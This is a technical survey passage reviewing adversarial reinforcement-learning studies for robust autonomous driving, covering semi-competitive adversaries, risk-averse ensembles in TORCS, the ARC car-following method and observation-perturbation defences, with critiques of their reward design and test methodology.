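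Later experiments on a simulated running robot show the same specialisation more directly. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the robot's observations at a constant strength during training. Each policy was robust to disturbances of about the strength it had trained on, but much less robust to considerably weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random during training gave broader robustness, and adapting it to the robot's situation did better still.

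An adversary that is too weak may also cause overfitting. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, argues that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving, which would leave the robot robust only to a weak opponent. This study too drops the zero-sum reward, though for nearly the opposite reason.

### Paying the adversary to hold back

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to pay the adversary for staying below its limit. They call the resulting game semi-competitive. If r₁ is the policy's reward for a step, the adversary receives

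r₂ = −r₁ + r_c,

where r_c is a bonus of 3 for each control whose disturbance is smaller than the maximum. An adversary that stays below the limit on both steering and acceleration therefore collects 6 per step. Setting the bonus to 0 gives back the zero-sum game. They tried several values and kept 3 because it gave the best results.

The bonus is all or nothing, so a steering error of 3.9 degrees earns as much as one of 0.1. It still discourages strong disturbances, because the adversary draws each error from a Gaussian distribution and cannot control it exactly. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, for example, an adversary with a mean error of 4 degrees reaches the limit half the time and earns an average steering bonus of 1.5 per step. With a mean of 2 degrees, it stays below the limit about 98% of the time and earns 2.9.

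This is meant to work as a curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. Early in training the policy drives badly whatever the adversary does, so a strong disturbance gains the adversary little over a weak one, and the bonus leads it to choose weak ones. As the policy improves, weak disturbances stop hurting it, and the adversary has to choose between the bonus and the damage a stronger disturbance would do. Ma and colleagues describe the ideal disturbance as the weakest one that causes a failure, since the policy can most easily learn to recover from that.

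The reward values do not quite match this description. Against a perfect driver, an adversary that stays below both limits earns −3.5 + 6 = 2.5 per step. If it forces the car off the road, it gets 5 for the failure plus that step's bonus, and nothing afterwards. With 100 steps left in the drive, letting the car continue earns it at least 250 before discounting. In the zero-sum game, the adversary would lose up to 3.5 on every step that the car stayed on the road, so it would try to end the drive as early as possible. The semi-competitive adversary does best by keeping the car on the road and nudging it away from the centre line. If the code followed the printed formula, the policy probably learned to hold its lane under persistent, moderate disturbances and got less practice at recovering from near-crashes.

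*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also drops the zero-sum reward, but uses a general-sum reward to concentrate the adversary's attacks on safety-critical events. Dropping the zero-sum reward therefore does not by itself make an adversary milder, and anyone who copies the semi-competitive reward should check which behavior it encourages.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the extra term as a penalty that grows with the size of the disturbance, which can mislead readers. Such a penalty would make a 3-degree error less attractive to the adversary than a 1-degree one, but the original bonus does not distinguish between the two. The survey's formula also adds the size of the disturbance to the adversary's reward, whereas a penalty should subtract it.

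*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) restrains the adversary without requiring a choice of bonus. It divides the controller's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, and the adversary tries to raise this ratio. Doubling every disturbance raises the ratio only if it more than quadruples the cost. On a simulated double pendulum under a steady sideways force of 4, controllers trained this way fell in 8% of trials, compared with 54% to 100% for the main alternatives, including RARL. On an easier single pendulum, the method brought no clear benefit, and without any disturbance its controllers had about three times the cost of ordinarily trained ones. Restraint seems to help most where a strong adversary could make the system unrecoverable. It is unclear whether that is true of a car that can steer five times as hard as its adversary.

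There is also some evidence that adapting the difficulty itself helps. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares a schedule that steadily makes disturbances more frequent with one that adjusts their frequency to the robot's performance, keeping the average exposure equal. The adaptive schedule better preserved performance in undisturbed conditions. Ma and colleagues made no such comparison, so their results cannot separate the benefit of a curriculum from that of a milder adversary.

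### Five policies with unequal training

All five policies use the same network, with four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 units, and the same learning algorithm, TRPO. The ordinary policy trained for 15,000 iterations with no disturbances. The others started from a copy of it taken after 5,000 iterations and then trained for 4,000 rounds, each with five updates for the policy and five for the adversary. Ma and colleagues chose these figures so that training after the first 5,000 iterations took about the same time for the ordinary policy and RARL.

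From the common starting point, the ordinary policy learned from 10,000 × 4,000 = 40 million samples, while each adversarially trained policy learned from 4,000 × 5 × 400 = 8 million. Batches also differed in size, with 4,000 samples in ordinary training and 400 in adversarial training. If a sample is one time step, which is how the study's software normally counts, a batch of 400 holds only two full drives, so the updates are noisy. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results of most adversarial methods to training that converged on a bad equilibrium and to adversaries that grew too strong. Small batches may also have contributed, but the study included no ordinary policy trained on batches of 400, so the size of their effect is unknown.

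### Four tests of 500 drives

Each test ran every policy for 500 drives under each condition and recorded the average reward and the share of drives that ended off the road.

The first test drew random disturbances from a Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter β varied from 1 to 10. Ma and colleagues explain that a larger β concentrates the disturbances near the limit. As β increased, the ordinary policy's reward fell faster than the others', and the semi-competitive policies did better than the zero-sum ones. The policy trained by fictitious self-play with the semi-competitive reward had the highest reward under the harshest conditions and never left the road, although the ordinary policy was nearly as safe.

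The printed formula for this test cannot be quite right. It produces only values at or above the training limit, and a larger β makes extreme values rarer. At β = 1, half of the disturbances would be more than twice the limit, but at β = 10 only about one in a thousand would be. The test should therefore get easier as β grows, yet the ordinary policy did worse. Taking the reciprocal of each value would fit the description, because the disturbances would then lie between zero and the limit and cluster closer to the limit as β grows. The code may have done this, in which case no disturbance in the test exceeded the training limit.

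For a more demanding test, the study froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, much as Littman had done with grid soccer. The ordinary policy began with a high reward and no failures, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary learned. The RARL policies earned about as much as the ordinary one. The semi-competitive reward lowered failure rates, and with fictitious self-play the rate stayed at zero throughout and the average reward was about 400. A fast car would earn about that much if it spent a quarter of the drive within 5 cm of the centre line and the rest just outside that range.

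The fictitious self-play policy in this test was the best-response network, although the theoretical guarantee applies to the average network. It was trained against a wider mix of disturbances than a RARL policy, which may explain why it coped with a new adversary.

The other two tests changed the car. Trials with a test vehicle from SAIC Innovation Center, part of the Chinese carmaker SAIC Motor, had shown that much of the mismatch with the simulator came from the steering. Simulated wheels reach any commanded angle at once, while real wheels take time to turn. One test therefore limited the change in steering angle to 4.5 degrees per step, so turning the wheels from full left to full right took nine steps, or 0.45 seconds. It also added random disturbances, uniformly distributed up to the limit used in training. In this test, every adversarially trained policy earned less reward than the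 ordinarily trained one, and many were less safe. Only fictitious self-play with the semi-competitive reward improved safety, and it earned slightly less reward.

The last test varied the distance from the car's centre of mass to each axle between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, again with random disturbances. The wheelbase could therefore range from 1 to 5 metres, and for the same steering angle the shortest car turns five times as fast as the longest. As before, one policy was safer than the ordinary one and most of the others were no better.

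The paper gives two different values for the distance from each axle to the centre of mass in the car used for training. The description of the simulator gives 1.5 metres, but the account of this last test gives 1 metre. The larger figure seems more likely because it is in the middle of the tested range and gives a realistic 3-metre wheelbase. If the smaller figure were correct, a 4-degree error would push the car half a lane sideways in 0.9 seconds instead of 1.1, and most of the cars in the test would have responded more slowly than the one used in training.

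Ma and colleagues conclude that most of the adversarial methods reduced both safety and efficiency across the four tests. The adversarially trained policies varied less from test to test than the ordinary one, but that is little advantage if a policy is consistently worse. Someone who had tried only RARL with the usual zero-sum reward would have concluded that adversarial training does not work for this task.

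### How far the one success carries

The successful policy had no failures in 500 drives, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or about one ten-second drive in 170. Ma and colleagues also report no repeated training runs from different random starts, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Repeats matter because results can vary widely between runs. In Lee and Lee's 20 runs of one method on the double pendulum, the standard deviation of the cost was more than half the mean. The semi-competitive policies also had an advantage over methods that received no comparable tuning, because their bonus of 3 was the best of several values tried.

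The study also did not include a policy trained with random disturbances. The ordinary policy was trained without any disturbances, so its decline under them may show only that training with some disturbance is better than training with none. Lee and Lee included this comparison. On the double pendulum, training with a random force beat RARL and the other established methods in most conditions, though a restrained adversary did better still under every force. On the single pendulum, training with a random force gave the worst result of any method once the masses changed. Random disturbances therefore compete well with adversarial training on some tasks but not others, and it is unknown whether they would do so for lane changing.

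The empty road further limits the conclusions, because the study does not test whether a policy can judge a gap, yield or respond to a driver who cuts in. Slowing down is also safer here than in traffic, where it may cause a collision from behind. The only evidence from the real car was an observation about its steering. No trained policy drove it, and Ma and colleagues left that to future work. Ma's doctoral thesis, *Deep reinforcement learning methods for autonomous driving safety and interactivity* (2021), again presents adversaries in training as an answer to the mismatch between simulation and the real world.

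An independent study with traffic supports part of the finding. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a car on a simulated four-lane highway and tested it in denser traffic, averaging over five training runs. Fictitious self-play again did better than RARL, and adding a reward for smaller disturbances raised the distance the car covered from 1,600 to 2,000 metres. However, their adversary changed the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, not the car's own controls, so the study confirms the ranking of the methods under a different kind of disturbance. Their own method, which did better than either, trains no adversary and instead uses the policy's estimate of its future return to find changes to the traffic that would lower it.

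Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, tested learned policies on physical cars at 1:25 scale in a roundabout. The policy set the acceleration of two cars, each leading a group of simulated human drivers, while a conventional controller steered. They trained versions of the policy with random noise or a zero-sum adversary disturbing the acceleration commands, the observations or both, then ran them on the model cars without further training.

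| Training | Mean travel time (s) | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human-driver model) | 23.6 | 47 | 0 |
| No noise | 22.8 | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise on controls | 23.1 | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise on observations | 23.0 | 18 | 0 |
| Random noise on both | 25.8 | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary on controls | 22.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary on observations | 21.4 | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary on both | 22.1 | 29 | 0 |

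Training against an adversary on the controls gave shorter travel times than training with random noise, and it led to no crashes. The comparison is uneven, though, because the random noise on the controls had a standard deviation of 0.5 while the adversary could add at most 0.1. The larger noise may explain the slower driving. The fastest policy, trained only against false observations, was the only one that crashed. It accelerated so hard that the two cars with learned policies hit each other. The reward penalised standing still, jerky driving and speeding but not collisions, so the average return would not have shown the danger.

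## Taking turns at the wheel and driving the car in front: two more single-scenario studies

The lane-change adversary acted at every step but could only make small changes to the controls. Two later studies gave the adversary more freedom. In one, it takes full control of the car one step in every eleven. In the other, it drives the car in front and has no access to the policy's controls. Both studies report far fewer crashes, but only the car-following study trained new adversaries against its finished policies.

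### Sharing one car on a speedway

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on the Michigan Speedway, a closed circuit in the racing simulator TORCS. The policy receives the last four camera frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and chooses among nine actions that combine steering with accelerating, coasting or braking. Let v be the car's speed, α the angle between its motion and the road, p its distance from the centre of the road and w the road's width. Each step then earns

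0.025 v (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w).

A car driving straight along the centre earns the full 0.025v, and a car halfway to the edge earns half of that. A damaged or stuck car instead receives −2.5, which Pan and colleagues call the catastrophe reward. They chose the factor of 0.025 to keep ordinary rewards much smaller in magnitude than this penalty.

The policy drives alone for the first 550,000 steps. After that, it takes ten steps, the adversary takes one, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has the same nine actions and receives the negative of the reward. When Pan and colleagues introduced the adversary at the start, the policy could not earn any reward.

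One step of hostile steering is rarely enough to crash a car, and the policy then has ten steps to correct it. The adversary therefore has to steer in the same direction over many turns. In one of the published drives, it pushed a car driven by an ordinarily trained policy steadily to the right until the car hit the wall, while random actions at the same rate had much less effect on the car's path. The policy's value estimates include the reward from the adversary's step as well as its own, so the policy can learn that handing over control close to the wall leads to low reward, even though the adversary made the last move.

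### Ten estimates for each action

Both players use a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each possible action. Pan and colleagues give the network ten heads, output branches that share image-processing layers but make separate estimates. Each update trains a random subset of the heads, so they learn from different samples of experience. Their estimates tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones.

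Pan and colleagues treat the variance of the ten estimates as a measure of risk. The policy scores an action by its estimated value minus 0.1 times the variance. The adversary has ten heads of its own and adds 0.1 times their variance instead of subtracting it.

Suppose that the policy has to choose between accelerating and coasting, and that its heads give these invented estimates:

| | Accelerate | Coast |
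|---|---|---|
| Heads 1 to 4 | 11 | 9.0 |
| Heads 5 and 6 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Heads 7 to 10 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Mean | 9 | 8.8 |
| Variance | 3.2 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 × variance | 0.32 | 0.003 |

During training, one randomly chosen head supplies the values for a whole drive. If that is head 5, accelerating has the higher value, 9 against 8.8. After the penalty, accelerating scores 8.68 and coasting 8.797, so the policy coasts. Head 1 would still accelerate. If the adversary's heads hold the same estimates with the signs reversed, its head 5 would coast on value alone, because −8.8 is higher than −9. With the bonus, accelerating scores −8.68 and coasting −8.797, so the adversary accelerates.

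In tests, the policy averages the ten heads and drops the penalty, so in this example it would accelerate after all. The penalty is also left out of the targets used to train the value estimates, so it can change the finished policy only indirectly, through the situations the car encounters during training.

### Fewer catastrophes, with one comparison missing

Pan and colleagues compared six ways of training. They tested each policy undisturbed, with a random action inserted after every ten of its own, and with a trained adversary's action inserted after every ten. The figures are average catastrophe rewards per drive, so values closer to zero are better.

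| Training | Undisturbed | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random actions, risk penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, risk penalty and bonus | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each catastrophic step subtracts 2.5, so a value of −0.1 corresponds to one such step in 25 drives. Plain DQN under attack averaged 1.6 such steps per drive, which is possible because a car can stay stuck for several steps. Pan and colleagues describe the figures as the "best" averages. If that means they were taken at the best moment in each training run, all six methods look somewhat better than they would at a moment chosen in advance.

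The risk penalty hardly helped the policy trained with random actions, whose result under attack went from −2.1 to −2.0. For the policy trained against an adversary, adding the risk terms improved the result from −1.0 to −0.1. But this step made the policy more cautious and the adversary bolder at the same time. The study has no run with only one of these changes, so the bolder adversary may account for most of the gain.

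The choice of test adversary also matters. In an extended abstract of the same title, Pan and Canny (2018) tested every model with "our trained adversarial agent", and the 2019 paper likewise uses a trained adversary without retraining it against each policy. If this adversary came from the run that produced the best policy, that policy had already faced it in training. Littman's test, which trains a new challenger against each frozen policy, would have removed this doubt. The abstract also gave the adversary's variance bonus a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, and neither paper reports how sensitive the results are to this weight.

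### What the variance measures

An action can be dangerous even when the heads agree on its value. Suppose that overtaking on a blind bend returns 10 half the time and −10 the other half. With enough experience, every head will estimate its value at about 0, so the variance across heads will be close to zero even though the variance of the outcomes is 100. The penalty would barely discourage overtaking here, but it would discourage a harmless manoeuvre that the policy had seldom tried.

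Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in driving policies. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot remove, such as whether a car will emerge from a hidden side road. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a policy trained on normal traffic first meets a speeding driver. Hoel and colleagues use the word "risk" only for aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. In their method, each head estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean, so the spread within a head measures aleatoric uncertainty and the spread between heads measures epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also separates the two.

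In these terms, Pan's policy avoids the unfamiliar, so calling it risk-averse is a little misleading. Unfamiliarity is arguably the better target for the adversary, because a policy has most to learn where it has least experience. But the adversary's bonus depends on its own heads, so it steers the adversary towards states that are unfamiliar to the adversary, and the policy may already handle these well.

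*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by rewarding some cars for making others uncertain. One network drives all the cars in a scene, and half of them earn extra reward for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours. The method measures uncertainty by how much the network's value estimates and action choices vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. It rewards the increase from one step to the next, because rewarding the level would encourage cars to stay near neighbours that were already uncertain. Like Pan and colleagues, Marvi and colleagues delay the adversarial pressure, in this case until halfway through training.

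Their results support using uncertainty as a guide to difficulty, since the most uncertain cars failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain ones. The gain in driving over ordinary self-play was smaller. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 99.29% to 99.41% on 10,000 Waymo scenes held out from training, and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2, a separate dataset not used in training. However, the overall collision rate on the Waymo scenes also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%.

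### An adversary in the car ahead

In *ARC* (Adversarially Robust Control), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) moved the adversary out of the policy's car. The policy controls only the gas and brake pedals of a car following another vehicle along a highway. It receives its car's speed, the speed difference between the two vehicles, and the time headway, which is the gap between them divided by its car's speed. At 30 metres per second, a headway of 2 seconds is a gap of 60 metres.

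The policy starts as a small network trained by imitation learning to copy the default driver of the simulator IPG CarMaker. That driver aims for a headway of 2 seconds. The network drove without a collision in ordinary tests, but Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, had found that it kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the car ahead was braking.

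The adversary drives the car ahead and receives a reward at each step of 1 divided by the headway in seconds, capped at 100. A 2-second headway gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, keeping that headway forever is worth only 50 in total, half the reward for a single step at the cap. This adversary therefore has a strong incentive to cause an actual collision, unlike the semi-competitive adversary in the lane-change study.

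### Keeping every collision avoidable

An unrestricted lead car could cause crashes that no follower could prevent. Kuutti and colleagues therefore keep its speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared. These limits are meant to ensure that any collision is the follower's mistake.

A calculation for the slipperiest road in the study suggests that the limits work for a follower at the target distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the follower can brake at about 3.9 metres per second squared. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the lead car brakes at the full 6 until it reaches 12, and the follower reacts after one second. The gap shrinks by

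18 × 1 + 18²/(2 × 3.9) − 18²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres,

which leaves 27 of the original 60. The minimum speed is essential here. If the lead car could brake to a standstill, the same formula with 30 in place of 18 would give about 70 metres, and the cars would collide.

The guarantee does not cover a follower that has already closed the gap to 20 metres at this speed. A crash may then be unavoidable, but the follower caused that by coming too close, which is the kind of error the adversary is supposed to find.

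### Learning from the adversary's loss

In most adversarial training each player has its own reward. In ARC the follower has none, and learns from the quantity that trains the adversary. The adversary consists of an actor network, which chooses accelerations, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward to expect. If μ(b | s) is the probability density that the actor gives to acceleration b in state s, and D is how much better the result was than the critic expected, the adversary's loss is

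L = −D log μ(b | s) − βH.

The last term encourages varied behaviour and has a very small weight. The adversary reduces L, mostly by making accelerations that turned out well more likely. ARC trains the follower to increase L. It can do this because it feeds the follower's pedal command into the adversary's network, so the algorithm can compute how a slightly different command would change L.

This is convenient because nobody has to write a reward for the follower or label its correct actions. A designer needs only the network's weights, however the network was first trained. But the signal is indirect, because L indicates how the adversary should adjust its behaviour, which is related to how dangerous the situation is but does not measure it.

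On its own, this training can ruin a policy that drove well. The same problem had appeared in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which pitted simulated humanoid robots against each other. Fine-tuning a robot against one adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the robot lost its ability to play against normal opponents. Newly trained adversaries also beat it at least as often as the original one had before the fine-tuning.

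ARC addresses the forgetting with a distillation penalty. The follower minimises

−L + 50,000 × |a − a₀|,

where a is its pedal command, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a₀ is the command that the original imitation policy would have given in the same state. A difference of 0.01 adds 500 to the loss. Because the penalty is proportional to the difference, its pull back towards the old command is equally strong at any distance. In principle, then, the follower keeps its old behaviour wherever the adversary's loss pulls less strongly and can depart from it a long way where the loss pulls harder.

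The penalty also applies in the states where the imitation policy makes its characteristic mistake. When the car in front brakes, the adversary's loss trains the follower to ease off, but the penalty pushes it back towards pressing the gas pedal.

### From one fixed adversary to fifty learning ones

Kuutti and colleagues trained seven versions of the follower. Two faced a single adversary that had stopped learning, and one of those two was trained without the distillation penalty. The other five faced 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 adversaries that kept learning. Each adversary had its own copy of the simulation, and all the copies updated one shared follower.

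They then froze each follower and trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. An episode lasts five minutes or until a collision. The collision counts below are averages over the five adversaries. The two right-hand columns come from a separate test in ordinary highway traffic.

| Follower | Collisions with new adversaries | Episodes before first collision | Average headway in ordinary traffic (s) | Collisions in ordinary traffic |
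|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 800 | 245 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Fixed adversary, no distillation | 0 | none occurred | 21.08 | 0 |
| Fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3 | 3.30 | 55 |
| 1 learning adversary | 1,150 | 16 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 456 | 538 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 224 | 532 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 25 | 78 | 1,146 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 50 | 320 | 775 | 1.99 | 0 |

The follower trained without distillation had no collisions, the best result of any follower, but it managed this by staying an average of 585 metres behind the car it was supposed to follow, compared with 57 metres for the original policy.

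Training with distillation against a fixed adversary produced the worst follower. New adversaries made it crash in 99.6% of episodes, and it also crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic, where the original never had. The distillation penalty therefore failed to prevent forgetting when the adversary was fixed. When the adversary also learned, the follower no longer crashed in ordinary traffic, but it was still more vulnerable to new adversaries than the original. ARC improved on the original only when it used five or more adversaries.

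The only version without distillation also had a single fixed adversary, so the ablation shows that distillation mattered in that setting, but not how much it contributed to the best version. Twenty-five learning adversaries might have kept the follower from staying so far back even without the penalty.

ARC's main result is a 90.25% drop in collisions, from 800 to 78. Part of the drop comes from new adversaries taking longer to find a weakness. They needed an average of 1,146 episodes to cause their first collision, up from 245. In the episodes after the first collision, the collision rate fell from roughly 35% to roughly 6%. That is still a large improvement, but the count of 78 might understate the damage adversaries could do with more than 2,500 episodes to learn in.

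Kuutti and colleagues suggest that the result got worse at 50 adversaries because they fixed the total number of training episodes at 2,500. Shared equally, that is 100 episodes per adversary in a group of 25 but only 50 in a group of 50, which may be too few for the follower to learn to counter each one. They expect that larger groups could still help if the number of episodes grew too, but they did not test this. They report only one training run of the follower for each group size, so chance may explain part of the difference between 78 and 320.

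Work on simulated robots found a similar pattern. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. Against a single adversary that always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, the same kind of overfitting as in the lane-change study. A group of adversaries can cover both directions, because a robot that leans north gives another adversary a reason to blow from the south. (Fictitious self-play gets its variety from the past behaviour of one adversary instead.)

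On a one-legged hopping robot with altered mass and friction, the average return was 1,182 without an adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three, so one adversary was again slightly worse than none. Vinitsky and colleagues also held the total amount of experience fixed, and on a further set of tests the hopper's robustness peaked at about three adversaries. They too suspected that each adversary was getting too little training, but could not confirm it either. The best number evidently depends on the task and the amount of training, so ARC's 25 can't be assumed to suit other driving problems.

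### Anchoring a policy without an adversary

Penalties for deviating from a reference policy have since become common in self-play driving. ARC uses the penalty to preserve an existing skill, while the newer work uses it to make a policy trained from scratch drive like a person. *SPACeR* (2025), for example, compares the policy's action probabilities at every step with those of a model pretrained on human driving.

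*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data such an anchor needs. In tests against replayed human traffic, self-play without an anchor caused collisions in 2.1% of drives. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving lowered this to 0.7%, although the car left the road more often (1.4% instead of 0.6%). With only ten minutes of data, the policy still caused fewer collisions than without an anchor, but its total collision rate, including collisions caused by other cars, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Such a penalty passes on the reference policy's faults as well as its strengths, which is a reason for caution when that policy has a known flaw, as in ARC.

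### Comparing the adversaries and the tests

Pan's adversary can do anything the driver can, but only for one step at a time. It is a reasonable model of a fault that briefly overrides the driver but a poor model of traffic, even though the paper's example of a catastrophe is another car suddenly hitting the policy's car. ARC's adversary behaves like a car that a driver might meet on the road, speeding up and braking erratically ahead, but it can do very little because it cannot steer, stop or change lanes.

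Pan and colleagues included policies trained with random actions, so they could show that a learned adversary adds something beyond disturbance. ARC has no such comparison, which matters because the imitation policy had learned from lead cars travelling at 17 to 30 metres per second, whereas the adversaries could slow to 12. In the 2020 tests, new adversaries caused about 487 collisions when they had to stay within the original speed range and 800 when they could go slower. Some of ARC's improvement may therefore come from practice at lower speeds, which ordinary slow traffic could also have provided.

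In 2020, Kuutti and colleagues had also tested a follower trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no adversarial training. In the same speed range, it had no collisions with the adversaries, compared with the 78 above. It sometimes followed more closely than the imitation policy, with a minimum headway in ordinary traffic of 1.1 seconds rather than 1.7. ARC is therefore best understood as a way to repair an existing policy, and someone free to choose the training method might not need it for this task.

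Pan's result depends more on its setting than ARC's does. The policy works from camera images of one circuit, and the study reports no test on a second track with different bends and scenery. ARC's follower receives three numbers that mean the same on any highway, so a change of road should matter less. However, ARC's new adversaries have the same reward, limits and learning algorithm as the ones the follower trained with, so testing against them cannot show how it would respond to a car cutting in from the next lane. The follower would detect such a car only as a sudden drop in headway and a jump in relative speed.

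## Falsifying what the policy observes: lane changes, ramps and left turns

An adversary can falsify the distances and speeds that the policy observes without directly changing the car or the traffic. The simulator still uses the cars' true positions to move them and count collisions, so any harm comes from the policy's response to the false values.

Two groups have developed defences against this kind of adversary. Xiangkun He, Chen Lv and others at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore began with highway lane changes in 2022 and later studied merging from on-ramps. *Toward trustworthy policy optimization for autonomous driving* by He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) continues this work. A group at Beijing Jiaotong University used one of the Singapore methods as the baseline in two studies of left turns across oncoming traffic. The defended policies complete most drives under attacks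 that make ordinary policies crash, but it is less clear which parts of the training are responsible.

### Sixteen numbers instead of an image

In *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), He, Yang and colleagues trained a policy that receives 16 numbers. Four describe the car itself: its speed, acceleration, rate of turning and lane. The other twelve give the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind, in the car's own lane and the lanes on either side. The adversary's perturbation budget allows it to multiply the observations by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and add or subtract up to 0.05.

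Pan's speedway policy, by comparison, receives more than 28,000 pixel values. Altered pixels can make a perception network miss a car, but an adversary that alters the state estimate can only shift distances and speeds within the budget, which represents measurement error.

In other ways this adversary is less constrained than a real sensor fault. In the left-turn studies it can change each number separately and choose again at every step, so a neighbouring vehicle's reported distance may grow even though, at its reported speed, it should be getting closer. A real tracking system would smooth out many such contradictions.

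False observations also limit how well any policy can drive. If the adversary can multiply the true gap by any factor from 0.8 to 1.2, a reported gap of 24 metres may be anything from 20 to 30 metres. If 20 metres calls for braking and 30 does not, the policy must either brake in both cases or risk a crash in one of them. A policy that avoids the risk therefore loses some speed, however well it is trained.

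The left-turn studies give their budgets as numbers without units, such as 0.05 for each input. Their policies observe neighbours up to about 200 metres away and drive at up to 15 metres per second. If the inputs are fractions of those ranges, a budget of 0.05 allows an error of 10 metres in a distance and 0.75 metres per second in a speed.

### Limiting how far the policy's choice can shift

In the lane-change study, the policy decides whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right, while a conventional car-following model sets the speed. The adversary is a search procedure rather than a second network. It looks for the perturbation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, not for one that causes a crash, and uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

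He and colleagues measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Call it D. Training then maximises the expected return subject to

D ≤ 0.0001.

Under this strict limit, if the policy gives two actions a probability of 50% each, false observations can change each probability by only about one percentage point.

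To enforce the limit, training subtracts λ(D − 0.0001) from the return, where the weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises λ while D is above the limit and lowers it while D is below, so the designer does not have to guess the right weight in advance. During training the car acts only on true observations, and the adversary's false versions serve only to calculate D.

The method reduced D, as intended. Under attack in traffic of normal density, D averaged 0.00007, compared with 0.0012 for soft actor-critic (SAC) and 0.0065 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), two standard learning algorithms without a defence. Although PPO's choices shifted almost a hundred times as much as the constrained policy's, PPO averaged the fewest collisions, with 0.30 (apparently per ten drives) against 0.55 for the constrained policy and 0.70 for SAC. In dense traffic the constrained policy had the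 fewest collisions, with 1.40 against 1.80 for both SAC and PPO, but these averages varied widely between test runs.

A policy can evidently make steady choices without being safe. It can meet the constraint by responding less to its observations, and a policy that ignored them would meet it perfectly. Only the reward discourages this, and in this study a collision subtracts just 0.1, while a single step at 35 metres per second adds 1. A crash lowers the total reward mainly by ending the drive early.

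The constraint also affected learning. When He and colleagues removed it, the same algorithm made no progress during training. They suggest that the constraint helps the policy explore. If so, some of its benefit has little to do with false observations, which complicates the comparison. *Towards safe autonomous driving*, a related lane-change paper, keeps the limit on policy change but replaces the search with an adversary that trains alongside the policy.

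### On-ramps and a rule that forbids risky actions

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024, *Engineering*) adds two things. The first is a zero-sum adversary network with two outputs. One output falsifies the observations to change the policy's choice as much as possible. The other represents changes in the environment as a set of weights on the policy's five actions, chosen to minimize the estimated return. The weights affect the policy only through its value estimates and do not alter the simulated road or tyres.

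The second addition is a safety mask based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas from Intel for the gap a following car needs to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. When the actual gap is smaller, the mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero, and it blocks lane changes in the same way. It also blocks braking when the car behind is too close. Taken literally, this rule would stop the policy from braking for an obstacle whenever another driver was tailgating the car.

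He and colleagues trained the policies on a highway with normal traffic. The table shows collisions per ten drives.

| Training | Normal traffic | Normal, attacked | Dense traffic | Dense, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 |
| SAC | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 |
| 2022 lane-change method | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
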